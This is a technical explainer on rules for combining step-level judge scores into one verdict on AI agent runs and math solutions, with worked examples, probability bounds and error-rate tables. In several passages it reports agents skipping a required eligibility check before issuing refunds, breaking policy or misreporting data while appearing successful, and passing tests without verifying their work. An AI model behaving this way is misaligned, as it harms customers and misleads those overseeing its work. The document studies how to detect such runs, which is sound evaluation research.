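# Min, Mean, Product and Any-Failure Rules for Combining Step and Chunk Judgments into One Verdict

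## What is being combined, and how can the verdict be wrong?

A combining rule turns the scores for the parts of a piece of AI work into one score, or one pass-or-fail verdict, for the whole. When one AI model checks another's work, it often scores the work piece by piece, but the user still has to accept or reject all of it. The work may be a mathematical solution that runs to many lines, or a record of dozens or hundreds of actions by an agent (a language model that acts through software tools). Common rules take the lowest score, average the scores, multiply them, or fail the whole if any piece looks bad. These rules can give opposite verdicts on the same scores.

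### One run and its scores

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure. To handle a refund, the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks that the order is eligible, issues the refund and replies. The software does not enforce the procedure. An agent can issue the refund without the eligibility check, and if the order was eligible at full price anyway, the customer receives the right sum and the same reply. Here is such a run, with invented scores between 0 (bad) and 1 (good):

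| Step | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the customer | 0.97 |
| 2 | Looks up the order | 0.98 |
| 3 | Reads the refund policy | 0.95 |
| 4 | Issues the refund without checking eligibility | 0.30 |
| 5 | Replies to the customer | 0.93 |

Suppose a run needs a score of at least 0.5 to pass. Its lowest score is 0.30, so the min rule rejects it. Its average is 0.83, so the mean rule accepts it. The right verdict depends on what the user means by a bad run.

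The whole record is a trajectory, and each row of the table is a step, one unit of the work as the agent produced it. When a transcript is very long, the judge may instead receive it in chunks, which are stretches of text sent separately. A step judge is any model that scores single steps or chunks. The combining rule f turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into a trajectory score f(s₁, …, sₙ), and the trajectory passes if that score reaches a cut-off c.

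Some step judges are general-purpose language models prompted for the task. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave such models a complete agent run and asked them to label every step +1, 0 or −1, with 0 for reasonable exploration that led nowhere, and to label the final result separately. Other step judges are process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score each step of a solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score and learns only from whether final answers are right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained both kinds on mathematics. The PRM needed people to label about 800,000 steps, while a program could label solutions for the ORM by checking their final answers.

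Step scores also differ in what the judge has read. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) defines the score at step t as a function of everything up to and including that step. A judge that receives one chunk on its own could not know that an eligibility check was missing from an earlier chunk.

### Why judge the work in pieces

The simplest reason is length. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, assembled 50 failed agent runs whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and they note that agent logs can reach millions. In the experiments for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, several models returned errors when asked to judge a run of hundreds of steps in one request, because of payload size, the number of images or the context window (the amount of material a model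 can take in at once). Judges may read a record poorly even when it fits in the window. Raj and colleagues found that judges tend to settle early on a plausible diagnosis and leave later evidence unread. When they prompted Claude Opus 4.8 over several turns to look for evidence it had not yet examined, its score for naming the cause of a failure rose from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 when they only asked it to reconsider. The two prompts worked equally well with GPT-5.5.

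Many errors are also easier to find locally. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted single faults in the work of research agents and tested whether a judge would score the original strictly above the faulty copy. With a scoring rubric, GPT-5.4 did so for 37.1% of reasoning faults when it scored whole trajectories and for 55.7% when it scored steps. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 24.1% and 55.4%. A tie counts as a failure in this test, so the low figures do not mean that the judges preferred the faulty copy. Other faults, such as shallow reflection and drifting off the topic, were easier to detect when the judge read everything. This limits judging in pieces, because no combining rule can recover a fault that affected none of the scores.

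### Errors on a piece and errors on the trajectory

A step judge can flag a good step or pass a bad one. Its step false-alarm rate is the share of good steps it flags, and its step miss rate is the share of bad steps it passes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a study of judges of mathematical solutions, uses the corresponding terms false rejection and false acceptance.

The combined verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts a bad trajectory, and a false fail rejects a good one. The false-pass rate is the share of bad trajectories accepted, and the false-fail rate is the share of good trajectories rejected. Because terminology varies, the term "false alarm rate" alone does not show whether errors are counted on whole trajectories, as Sadhuka and colleagues count them, or on individual steps or chunks.

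Errors on steps do not translate directly into errors on trajectories. Suppose the judge had given the unchecked refund 0.90 and the policy lookup 0.40, missing the bad step and flagging a good one. A rule that fails a run on any score below 0.5 would still reject this one, which is the right verdict if a skipped check makes a run bad. Under the same rule, one false alarm in a faultless run of forty steps would fail the whole run, even though the judge was wrong on only 2.5% of the steps.

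Bad trajectories often contain several errors, so the judge has several chances to catch one. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate 148 agent records and counted 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per record, though they had given some of the agents constraints meant to bring errors out. If the rule lets one flag decide the verdict, a judge can miss most of the errors in such a record and still reach the right verdict.

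The meaning of a published error rate depends on its denominator. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had a language model judge whole customer-service transcripts and compared its verdicts with human labels. On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the study reports 39.9% false passes and 1.8% false fails. These are shares of all episodes, since together with the 58.4% of cases in which judge and humans agreed, they add up to 100% apart from rounding. The human labels marked about 43% of episodes as bad, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the bad episodes.

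### Three meanings of "bad"

Both error rates depend on what counts as a bad trajectory, and researchers use three standards. Under a step standard, a trajectory is bad if any step is wrong. Under a result standard, it is bad if the final answer or the final state of the world is wrong. Under a quality standard, it is bad if the work as a whole is poor, whether or not it succeeded.

The refund run is bad on the step standard, because the agent paid out money before confirming that the order qualified, but good on the result standard, because the right customer got the right amount. It could be good or bad on a quality standard, depending on how heavily the rubric weighs one omission against four steps done well.

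The choice of standard changes the error rates even when every verdict stays the same. Take 100 invented runs at the support desk: 80 are faultless, 10 skip the check but refund the right amount, and 10 refund the wrong amount. Suppose the combined verdict accepts all 80 faultless runs, 8 that skip the check and 2 that refund the wrong amount. Under the step standard, 20 runs are bad and the verdict accepts 10 of them, a false-pass rate of 50%. Under the result standard, 10 runs are bad and it accepts 2, a rate of 20%. The two rejected runs that skipped the check are correct rejections under the step standard but false fails under the result standard.

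In real data, the correctness of a run's steps often doesn't match the run's outcome. Fan and colleagues had people label every step of 1,000 agent runs from four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8.0%, or about one per run, were wrong. The wrong steps are probably concentrated in fewer runs than that average suggests, because the labelling rule also marks later steps as wrong if they depend on an uncorrected mistake.

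*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) classed as "corrupt" 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the same benchmark counts as successes, depending on the agent and the kind of task. These runs reached the required end state but broke a policy, misreported data or ignored what the user had asked for. A GPT-5 judge assessed each run on six dimensions, and a violation on any one of them disqualified the run. This is an any-failure rule over dimensions instead of steps, so false alarms on any of the six would increase the number of runs classed as corrupt.

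A trajectory can also be poor work even when its steps and result pass. A student who is supposed to solve an equation analytically may instead find the root numerically, by bisection. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines such shortcuts in science problems. A checker that looked for wrong steps passed 14.7% of the correct solutions that avoided what the problem tested, and it flagged 53.0% of the correct solutions that took no shortcut, because of local slips. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored the quality of 1,136 coding-agent runs whose final code passed its tests. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, repeatedly broke the code or failed to verify its work.

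The result standard is popular largely because its labels are easy to obtain, and it may also be the one on which people agree most. Im had two annotators label 120 episodes separately for correct handling of the task, compliance with policy, and whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone. Before they settled their differences, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) was 0.686 on the task and only 0.306 on policy, even after a meeting to align their criteria. Afterward, 68 episodes passed on the task, 83 on policy and 67 on the database decision.

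Researchers sometimes design a score to measure one thing and test it against another. Lightman and colleagues define their PRM's score for a solution as the probability that every step is correct, but they evaluate the PRM by whether the solutions it picks have the right final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning therefore counts as a success, even though a low score for it would be accurate.

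### Verdicts and rankings

A combined score has two uses. One is to reach a verdict on a single trajectory by comparing its score with a fixed cut-off. The other is best-of-N selection, in which a system produces N candidate solutions to the same task and keeps the one with the highest score.

A bias that affects all candidates equally doesn't change which one wins in best-of-N selection, but it can change verdicts that depend on a fixed cut-off. If a harsh judge takes 0.4 off every trajectory score, two candidates at 0.83 and 0.70 drop to 0.43 and 0.30. The first still wins, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the harsh judge rejects both, where a fair judge would have accepted both. Sahoo and colleagues' quality score, which runs from 0 to 100, has a similar shift because it adds 10 points to every run that passes its tests. This leaves the order among passing runs unchanged. But a passing run counts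 as lucky when it scores below 47, and the researchers derived that number from a different score without the extra term. The cut-off is therefore effectively 37 before the 10 points are added. Had it been 47 before the addition, the share of lucky passes would have been the same or higher.

The protection holds only while the bias is equal. If each additional step lowers the combined score a little, a sound twelve-step solution can lose to a flawed six-step one. Unlike a cut-off, ranking also always returns a winner, even when all N candidates are bad, and it requires a good candidate to outscore every rival, including any that scored well by luck. When Wang and colleagues asked judges to pick the original from a group with four to seven faulty copies, accuracy was lower than with single pairs, and it fell most for judgments of the agent's process.

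Two summary measures, AUROC and F1, recur in this literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen good trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When bad trajectories are the class to be detected, precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are bad, and recall is the share of bad trajectories that the judge flags.

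AUROC needs no cut-off and doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, so it cannot show whether a particular cut-off is in the right place. It can also understate a judge's value for best-of-N selection. Scoring every candidate low on one task and high on another lowers the AUROC computed over both tasks together, but doesn't affect which candidate is chosen within each task.

F1 depends on the cut-off and on how common faulty runs are. One of Mohammadi's judges, a model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its F1 was still 0.852, because 300 of the 400 runs were faulty. If only 5% of runs were faulty, a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.10.

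## What does each rule compute, and what does it assume?

The table gives eight combining rules for a trajectory of n steps with scores s₁, …, sₙ and a cut-off c.

| Rule | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Any-failure | pass if sᵢ ≥ c for every i | One flagged step fails the trajectory |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | The score of the weakest step |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | Doubts about all the steps multiply together |
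| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | The single score that, repeated n times, gives the same product |
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | The average score |
| Mean of the k lowest | average of the k smallest scores | The average over the weakest part of the work |
| Share of steps passed | (number of steps with sᵢ ≥ c) / n | The fraction of steps without a flag |
| Last step | sₙ | The score at the end of the work |

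"Mean" on its own refers to the arithmetic mean. The mean of the k lowest scores equals the minimum when k is 1 and the mean of all the scores when k is n, so raising k moves the result from the minimum toward the mean.

Several rules often appear in the same system. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a PRM for subjects beyond mathematics, defines the minimum, last-step and mean rules. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the minimum for best-of-N selection but the product for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) treats the rule as a component to test separately from the step judge, because the product, geometric mean, minimum and last step can produce different rankings from the same scores.

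For scores between 0 and 1, the product is at most the minimum, which is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean. The product is therefore the strictest of the four at a shared cut-off. If a judge gives only zeros and ones, the product, minimum and geometric mean are all 1 when every step passes and 0 otherwise, while the arithmetic mean is the share of steps passed. The choice between the product and the minimum therefore matters only when the judge gives some scores strictly between 0 and 1.

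### Two identities

The any-failure rule at cut-off c gives the same verdict as comparing the minimum score with c, because every score is at least c exactly when the smallest one is. The minimum is therefore the highest cut-off at which the trajectory would still pass.

Lightman and colleagues used this rule when their large PRM labelled solutions for training smaller models. They counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and a solution as right only if it had no such step. This is equivalent to the min rule with a cut-off of 0.8. They chose a cut-off this high because the PRM was slightly biased toward calling steps right.

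The second identity concerns the product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(s₁ × … × sₙ) = log s₁ + … + log sₙ

Dividing the sum of the log scores by n, the number of steps, and undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean, which is the product normalized for length. The two rules therefore always rank candidates with the same number of steps in the same order, and can disagree only when the candidates differ in length.

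A fixed cut-off on the product also requires higher step scores as the number of steps grows. For the product to reach 0.5, the geometric mean of the step scores must be at least 0.871 over 5 steps, 0.966 over 20 and 0.993 over 100.

Best-of-N selection picks the same winner from products as from sums of logarithms, because the logarithm preserves order. Weighted voting can pick different winners, because it adds scores across solutions, and adding products is not equivalent to adding their logarithms. Anyone using weighted voting therefore has to choose a scale as well as a rule.

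A score of zero has no finite logarithm, so *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which judges solutions to problems with images, adds a small constant to each score before taking the geometric mean. It also uses a geometric mean to combine checks on a solution's claims about what the image shows, because one misread premise can invalidate everything after it. A near-zero score lowers the geometric mean sharply on a short list, but the effect fades as the list grows. If one score is 0.01 and the rest are 1, the geometric mean is 0.63 over 10 items and 0.955 over 100.

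### One example, several rankings

The following three trajectories are invented examples. A has 20 steps, all scored 0.95. B has four steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.60. C has 19 steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.10.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.358 | 0.576 | 0.083 |
| Minimum | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Geometric mean | 0.950 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.950 | 0.912 | 0.946 |
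| Mean of the 2 lowest | 0.950 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| Share of steps at 0.5 or above | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Last step, if the weak step comes earlier | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The product ranks B first because A's twenty step scores, each slightly below 1, multiply to less than B's scores, only one of which is low. The minimum ranks A first because A has no low score, and the mean ranks A first because A has the highest average.

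Only the arithmetic mean ranks C above B. C's weak step scores 0.89 below its other steps, but because C has 20 steps, this lowers the mean by just 0.045. B's weak step scores only 0.39 below its other steps, but it lowers the mean by 0.078 because B has five steps. The geometric mean ranks B above C, but by only 0.013.

The share of steps passed depends on the cut-off. At 0.5, B ranks above C. At 0.7, B's weak step also fails, so C ranks higher, with a share of 0.95 to B's 0.80. The last step's score doesn't reveal the weak step in either trajectory unless the weak step comes last.

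### The probability that every step is right

Even if each score is exactly the probability that its step is right, the scores do not determine the probability that all the steps are right, which is what matters under the step standard. That probability also depends on how errors at different steps depend on one another.

Suppose a trajectory has two steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being correct. Over 100 such trajectories, each step is wrong 10 times. If both steps are wrong in the same 10 trajectories, 90 trajectories have no errors. If the errors are independent, 81 have none, and if the errors never coincide, 80 have none.

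For n steps, the probability that all are right lies between two limits, the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, s₁ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ min(s₁, …, sₙ)

The upper bound holds because a trajectory cannot be faultless more often than its weakest step is right. For the lower bound, step i is wrong with probability 1 − sᵢ, so the chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities. The chance that every step is right is therefore at least 1 minus that sum. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the same bounds one event at a time, by showing that each added event lowers the probability by no more than its own chance of failing. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2020) shows that nobody can tighten the bounds without knowing more about how the events are related. As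 long as no step's correctness logically determines another's, some pattern of errors reaches each bound.

The minimum correctly gives the probability that every step is correct if the other steps go wrong only when the weakest one does. The product is right if errors are independent. The lower bound is right if no two steps are ever wrong together, provided the chances of error add up to no more than 1.

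In the example, the probability that a trajectory is faultless lies between 0 and 0.95 for A, between 0.56 and 0.60 for B, and between 0 and 0.10 for C. B is therefore more likely to be faultless than C whatever the pattern of errors, so ranking C above B, as the mean does, is wrong by the step standard.

A and B are harder to order. A's twenty scores may all be 0.95 because of a single doubt, such as whether the problem gives its angles in degrees. If the solver read the problem correctly, every step is right, so the probability that all twenty are right is 0.95. If the steps are instead unrelated calculations, each with its own 5% risk of error, that probability is 0.358. Although the scores are identical in both cases, the minimum gives the correct probability in the first and the product in the second.

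Many real cases probably fall in between. If getting the earlier steps right never makes a later step less likely to be right, the probability that every step is right lies between the product and the minimum. This assumption seems reasonable for a proof in which later lines build on earlier ones, but it leaves a wide range for A, from 0.358 to 0.95.

The lower bound is useful as a guarantee, but it can't serve as a general model of how errors behave. Gilio and Sanfilippo find that the minimum and the product can each give consistent probabilities for three events and every pair among them, while the lower bound sometimes cannot. For example, if three steps each have a 0.5 probability of being right, the lower bound gives every pair a probability of 0 of being right together. This is impossible, because the probabilities of three events that never overlap cannot add up to 1.5.

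The product assumes that the scores are accurate as well as that errors are independent. Suppose each of A's steps has a 99% chance of being right, but the judge is too cautious. If errors are independent, A is faultless with probability 0.818, but the product gives 0.358. The minimum, as an estimate for a single step, is off by only 0.04.

### What the averages estimate

If the scores are accurate, the mean is the expected share of good steps, not the probability that all steps are right. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because expected values add either way. The mean is the natural rule when the quality standard counts every step equally.

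The mean and the length together also determine the Fréchet lower bound. A trajectory of n steps with mean m has n(1 − m) expected wrong steps, and the lower bound is 1 minus that number, or 0 if the result is negative. A has 1.00 expected wrong steps, B has 0.44 and C has 1.09. The means of A and C are close because each has about one expected error in twenty steps, but in C nearly all of that expectation comes from one identifiable step.

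An average can hide a failure. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) scores agent runs from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. In one example, a run scores 5 for search, 5 for extraction and 1 for reasoning, and its weighted average of 3.8 passes a cut-off of 3.5. To prevent this, *AdaRubric* requires a minimum score on each dimension, which is an any-failure rule with a separate cut-off for each item. It also recommends taking the minimum over steps for agents on safety-critical tasks, where any failed step disqualifies the run.

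Ding's further claim that no cut-off on the weighted average can prevent such masking is too strong for scores with a ceiling. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single step at 0 limits the mean of n steps to at most 1 − 1/n, so any higher cut-off catches it. But this limit rises from 0.80 for 5 steps to 0.99 for 100, and a cut-off above 0.99 would reject most long trajectories that a judge scores with any doubt.

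Plain averaging also assumes that every step deserves equal weight. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025), a study of questions about tables, argues that this lets irrelevant steps affect the score as much as decisive ones. It reports that giving the final steps more weight improved accuracy on four datasets. Ding's default rule also gives later steps more weight, and it multiplies each score by the step's relevance to the dimension. But the published formula leaves relevance out of the denominator, so a step with zero relevance counts as a score of zero when it should drop out of the average.

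Taking the mean removes one advantage that longer runs would have if step scores were summed, which is extra reward merely for taking more steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for training agents that operate a computer, averages step scores for this reason.

The geometric mean is harder to interpret as a probability than either the product or the mean. Three independent stages that each succeed half the time have a geometric mean of 0.5, but all three succeed only 12.5% of the time. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, takes the geometric mean of three stage scores and warns against reading the result as the chance of completing the whole process. Its stages are also separate tasks, so the benchmark never has an agent carry one stage's output into the next.

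### When multiplication needs no independence

The product can be exact even when errors are strongly related. The chain rule of probability states that

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step n right, given all earlier steps right)

If each score is a conditional probability of this kind, multiplying the scores always gives the correct probability. In the example of the ambiguous angles, the first score would be 0.95 and the remaining nineteen would be 1, because no doubt remains once the first step is right. The product would be 0.95, the true probability.

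Lightman and colleagues had people label each solution only up to its first wrong step, so every labelled step followed steps that the labellers had accepted. A PRM trained on such labels learns how often a step is right when the earlier steps are right. This is a better reason to multiply the scores than assuming that the steps are independent.

However, a judge can read the earlier steps without assuming that they are right. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's score as the probability that it contains no error, given the question and the text so far, and multiplies these scores to get the solution's score. It too notes that labelled solutions stop at the first error. But its judge is a general mathematical model that answers questions such as whether a step contains an error, and such a question doesn't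 specify how to judge a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

Suppose the judge is 50% sure that step 3 is wrong, and gives 0.5 to each of five later steps because they rely on it. The six steps are then either all right or all wrong, so the chance that they are all right is 0.5. The minimum gives this value, but the product gives 0.016 because it counts the same doubt six times. Fan and colleagues' labelling rule for agent runs, which marks later steps as wrong if they depend on an uncorrected mistake, would teach a judge to score dependent steps this way.

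The conditional reading also makes the product insensitive to how the work is divided, provided the judge scores consistently. If a judge gives 0.81 to a long step and 0.9 to each half of it, the product is the same either way. The minimum rises from 0.81 to 0.9 when the step is split, and both means generally change too. But if a judge gives about 0.97 to every harmless line, however short, each added line break lowers the product.

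Value scores need different treatment because each one estimates the chance that the work so far will lead to a right answer, and so already takes account of every earlier step. Suppose the values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 as a solver makes progress on a hard problem. The last-step rule correctly gives 0.9 as the estimated chance that the answer is right, but this doesn't guarantee that the steps are right. The product is 0.216, because it counts the difficulty of the same problem four times. The minimum is 0.5, which was the estimate before most of the work was done.

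Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that both the product and the minimum of value scores are biased estimates of whether the answer is right, and that the product favours solutions with fewer steps. They also show how to turn values into factors that can be multiplied, using the ratio Vₜ / Vₜ₋₁ for step t, where Vₜ is the value after that step. A ratio above 1 means that the step improved the chances of success. When the ratios are multiplied, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value divided by the starting one. All candidates for the same problem share the starting value, so this product ranks them in the same order as their final values.

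Feng and colleagues use the square roots of these ratios to reduce random variation when they sample solutions. With perfect values, the product still ends at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because 1 and 0 are their own square roots.

### Training a judge so that its scores can be multiplied

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to obtain conditional scores by design. Their conditional reward model reads the question and the first t steps and predicts h(t), the probability that step t goes wrong given that no earlier step has. The score for the step is 1 − h(t). By the chain rule, the probability of getting through all T steps is

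S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Survival analysis uses the same calculation, where h is the risk of death in each period and S is the chance of being alive at the end.

Zhang and colleagues define a solution as having gone wrong when it can no longer lead to the right answer. A solution that contains an error but still ends correctly has never gone wrong in this sense. S(T) is therefore the probability of a right answer, which suits the result standard, whereas Lightman and colleagues' product is meant for the step standard.

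The running product S(t) also differs from a value score, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. S(t) starts at 1, even on a problem that the solver will probably fail, and can only decrease, whereas a value score starts at the solver's actual chance of success and can rise. The two have the same meaning only at the last step. Because S(t) never rises, its last value is also its minimum over the whole solution, so someone who already has the running products should take the last one and not multiply them again.

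The training objective has three parts. It trains the model to raise S(T) for solutions with a right answer and lower it for solutions with a wrong one. For wrong answers, it also trains the model to place the failure at a particular step z, by raising the probability that the first z − 1 steps survive and step z fails. The step labels come from Math-Shepherd, an existing dataset whose labels were made by having a model complete partial solutions, so a label can depend on how capable that model was.

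The part about location is essential because, without it, the objective fits only the final outcome, as an ORM does, and many different sets of step scores have the same product. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the model's best-of-128 accuracy on 500 competition problems was 38.2%, compared with 49.2% for an ordinary ORM. With a tenth of the location labels, accuracy rose to 47.6%, and with all of them it rose to 56.6%. An ordinary PRM trained on the same data reached 54.6%.

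Zhang and colleagues also pooled solutions to different questions and tested whether higher scores went with right answers, which requires a score to mean the same thing on every question. Their model's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.801 on the competition problems, against 0.781 for the ordinary PRM, and 0.850 against 0.845 on a set of school-level problems. These gains are small, given that the main argument for the method is that its scores are comparable across questions.

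The objective also prevents S(T) from being an accurate probability, because a failed solution contributes two penalty terms and a successful one contributes only one. If a solution has a single step that is wrong half the time, the two penalties for failure are identical, and the average loss is lowest when h is 2/3. S(T) would then be 1/3, although the true chance of success is 1/2. In this simple case the distortion preserves the order of candidates, but a fixed cut-off on S(T) would reject more good solutions than it would if S(T) were accurate.

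## How do errors build up when one flagged piece fails the whole?

Many step judges either flag a step or pass it. Let a be the judge's step false-alarm rate and b its step miss rate. If the judge's errors on different steps are independent, a, b and the length of the trajectory determine how often the any-failure rule gives the wrong verdict. The same applies to chunks.

### False fails rise with length

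A good trajectory of n steps passes only if the judge passes every step, which happens with probability (1 − a)^n. Therefore

false-fail rate = 1 − (1 − a)^n

| Step false-alarm rate | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 98.2% |

These lengths are realistic for agents. The 1,140 runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating the causes of agent failures, have a median length of 145 steps. To keep false fails to 5% at that length, a judge could flag only about one in every 2,800 good steps.

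A trial on short runs can't show that a judge is this accurate. One of Mohammadi's step judges, a 14-billion-parameter model, flagged none of 100 clean six-step runs. The 95% confidence interval allows a false-fail rate of up to 3.6% per six-step run. A judge with that rate would fail 59% of good 145-step runs.

When any flag fails the work, repeating the judgment adds more chances for a false alarm. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a rule that fails a proof if any of up to eight runs flags any step. With eight runs, a 20-step proof has 160 chances to fail.

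### Why false passes fall with length

A trajectory with m bad steps passes only if the judge misses all of them and raises no false alarm on the other n − m steps:

false-pass rate = b^m × (1 − a)^(n − m)

Suppose the judge misses 30% of bad steps and flags 2% of good ones. A 50-step trajectory with one bad step passes with probability 0.3 × 0.98^49, or about 11%, even though the judge misses the bad step 30% of the time. In the other 19% of trajectories, the judge misses the bad step but flags a good one, so the rule correctly fails the trajectory because of a false flag.

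The next table uses the same judge and compares trajectories that have one bad step with good trajectories of the same length. The differences are calculated before rounding.

| Steps | Bad trajectories rejected | Good trajectories rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 18.3% | 56.7 points |
| 50 | 88.9% | 63.6% | 25.3 points |
| 200 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 1.2 points |

The difference in the last column shows that the verdict becomes almost useless as trajectories get longer, even though the judge flags more of the bad ones. Mohammadi calls this difference paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share it flags among the clean runs from which the faulty ones were made. In one test, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four kinds of fault that leave the reply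 unchanged. Its paired discrimination was zero because it had no way to detect these faults.

The any-failure rule does better when trajectories are short and bad ones contain several errors. With five bad steps, the judge in the example would miss all of them only 0.24% of the time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems, and applied the any-failure rule to both the experts' labels and the judges' verdicts. The solutions averaged about nine steps, and the faulty ones averaged at least four wrong steps. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on good and bad items, was higher on whole solutions than on steps for most judges. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 77.6% on solutions and 65.3% on steps, but UniversalPRM-7B, a PRM, scored 54.7% on solutions and 64.2% on steps.

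### Requiring more than one flag

A more lenient rule fails a trajectory only if the judge flags at least k steps. When k is 2, a good trajectory survives one false alarm, so

false-fail rate = 1 − (1 − a)^n − n × a × (1 − a)^(n − 1)

For any k, the false-fail rate is 1 minus the binomial probability of at most k − 1 flags among n good steps. A trajectory with one bad step passes the two-flag rule if the judge raises no false alarms, whether or not it catches the bad step. It also passes if the judge raises exactly one false alarm and misses the bad step:

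false-pass rate = (1 − a)^(n − 1) + b × (n − 1) × a × (1 − a)^(n − 2)

In the 50-step example, requiring two flags lowers false fails from 64% to 26% but raises false passes from 11% to 48%. The difference between the rejection rates for bad and good trajectories stays at 25 points, so requiring two flags doesn't separate the two groups any better.

This difference has a simple formula. Replacing a good step with a bad one raises the chance of a flag there from a to 1 − b. That flag changes the verdict only if the other steps have produced exactly k − 1 flags:

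difference = (1 − a − b) × P(exactly k − 1 flags on the other n − 1 steps)

At 200 steps, the best values of k, 4 and 5, give a difference of about 13 points, compared with 1.2 when one flag is enough to fail the trajectory. A well-chosen k helps with long trajectories, but it recovers only a small part of the judge's 68-point difference on a single step. Requiring a second flag adds fewer false passes when errors are numerous. With five bad steps among the 50, the two-flag rule has a false-pass rate of only 1.3%.

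Another option is to check each flag again before counting it. Suppose a second check dismisses 90% of false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of correct flags. The false-alarm rate drops to 0.2% and the miss rate rises to 37%. For 50-step solutions, the any-failure rule then fails 10% of those with no bad steps and passes 34% of those with one, so the rejection rates differ by 57 points. These rates are invented, but *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found a large gain from validating each proposed error. With both methods limited to rejecting 5% of valid solutions, its method caught 70.4% of the invalid solutions in one set of competition problems, compared with 38.4% for voting.

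### When errors share a cause

The calculations so far assume that false alarms on different steps are independent, which is often wrong. If the judge misreads the task, it may flag many steps of a correct solution, and it may pass every step of a solution that rests on the same misreading. If it is biased against a house style, it may flag harmless steps throughout any trajectory written in that style.

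Suppose the judge flags 20% of good steps in one trajectory in ten and none in the others, which gives the same 2% average false-alarm rate. The false-fail rate for n steps is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^n). It is 8.9% at 10 steps and never exceeds 10%, because the other nine trajectories in ten are never falsely failed, whatever their length. The next table compares this judge with the independent one at 50 steps, with one bad step in each bad trajectory and a 30% miss rate throughout.

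| False alarms | Flags needed to fail | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 64% | 11% |
| Independent | 2 | 26% | 48% |
| Concentrated in one trajectory in ten | 1 | 10% | 27% |
| Concentrated in one trajectory in ten | 2 | 10% | 90% |

False passes rise from 11% to 27% because false alarms accidentally reject fewer bad trajectories. Requiring two flags is now a serious mistake. It saves almost no good trajectories, since those with any false alarms usually have many, and it passes nearly every bad trajectory outside the affected tenth.

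Misses can share a cause too. A judge that misses each bad step 30% of the time will miss all five bad steps in an answer 0.24% of the time if the misses are independent, but 30% of the time if one misunderstanding hides all five. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves a related limit for panels of critics: if some errors give no signal to any critic in a family, adding more critics from that family cannot reduce the number of those errors that get through.

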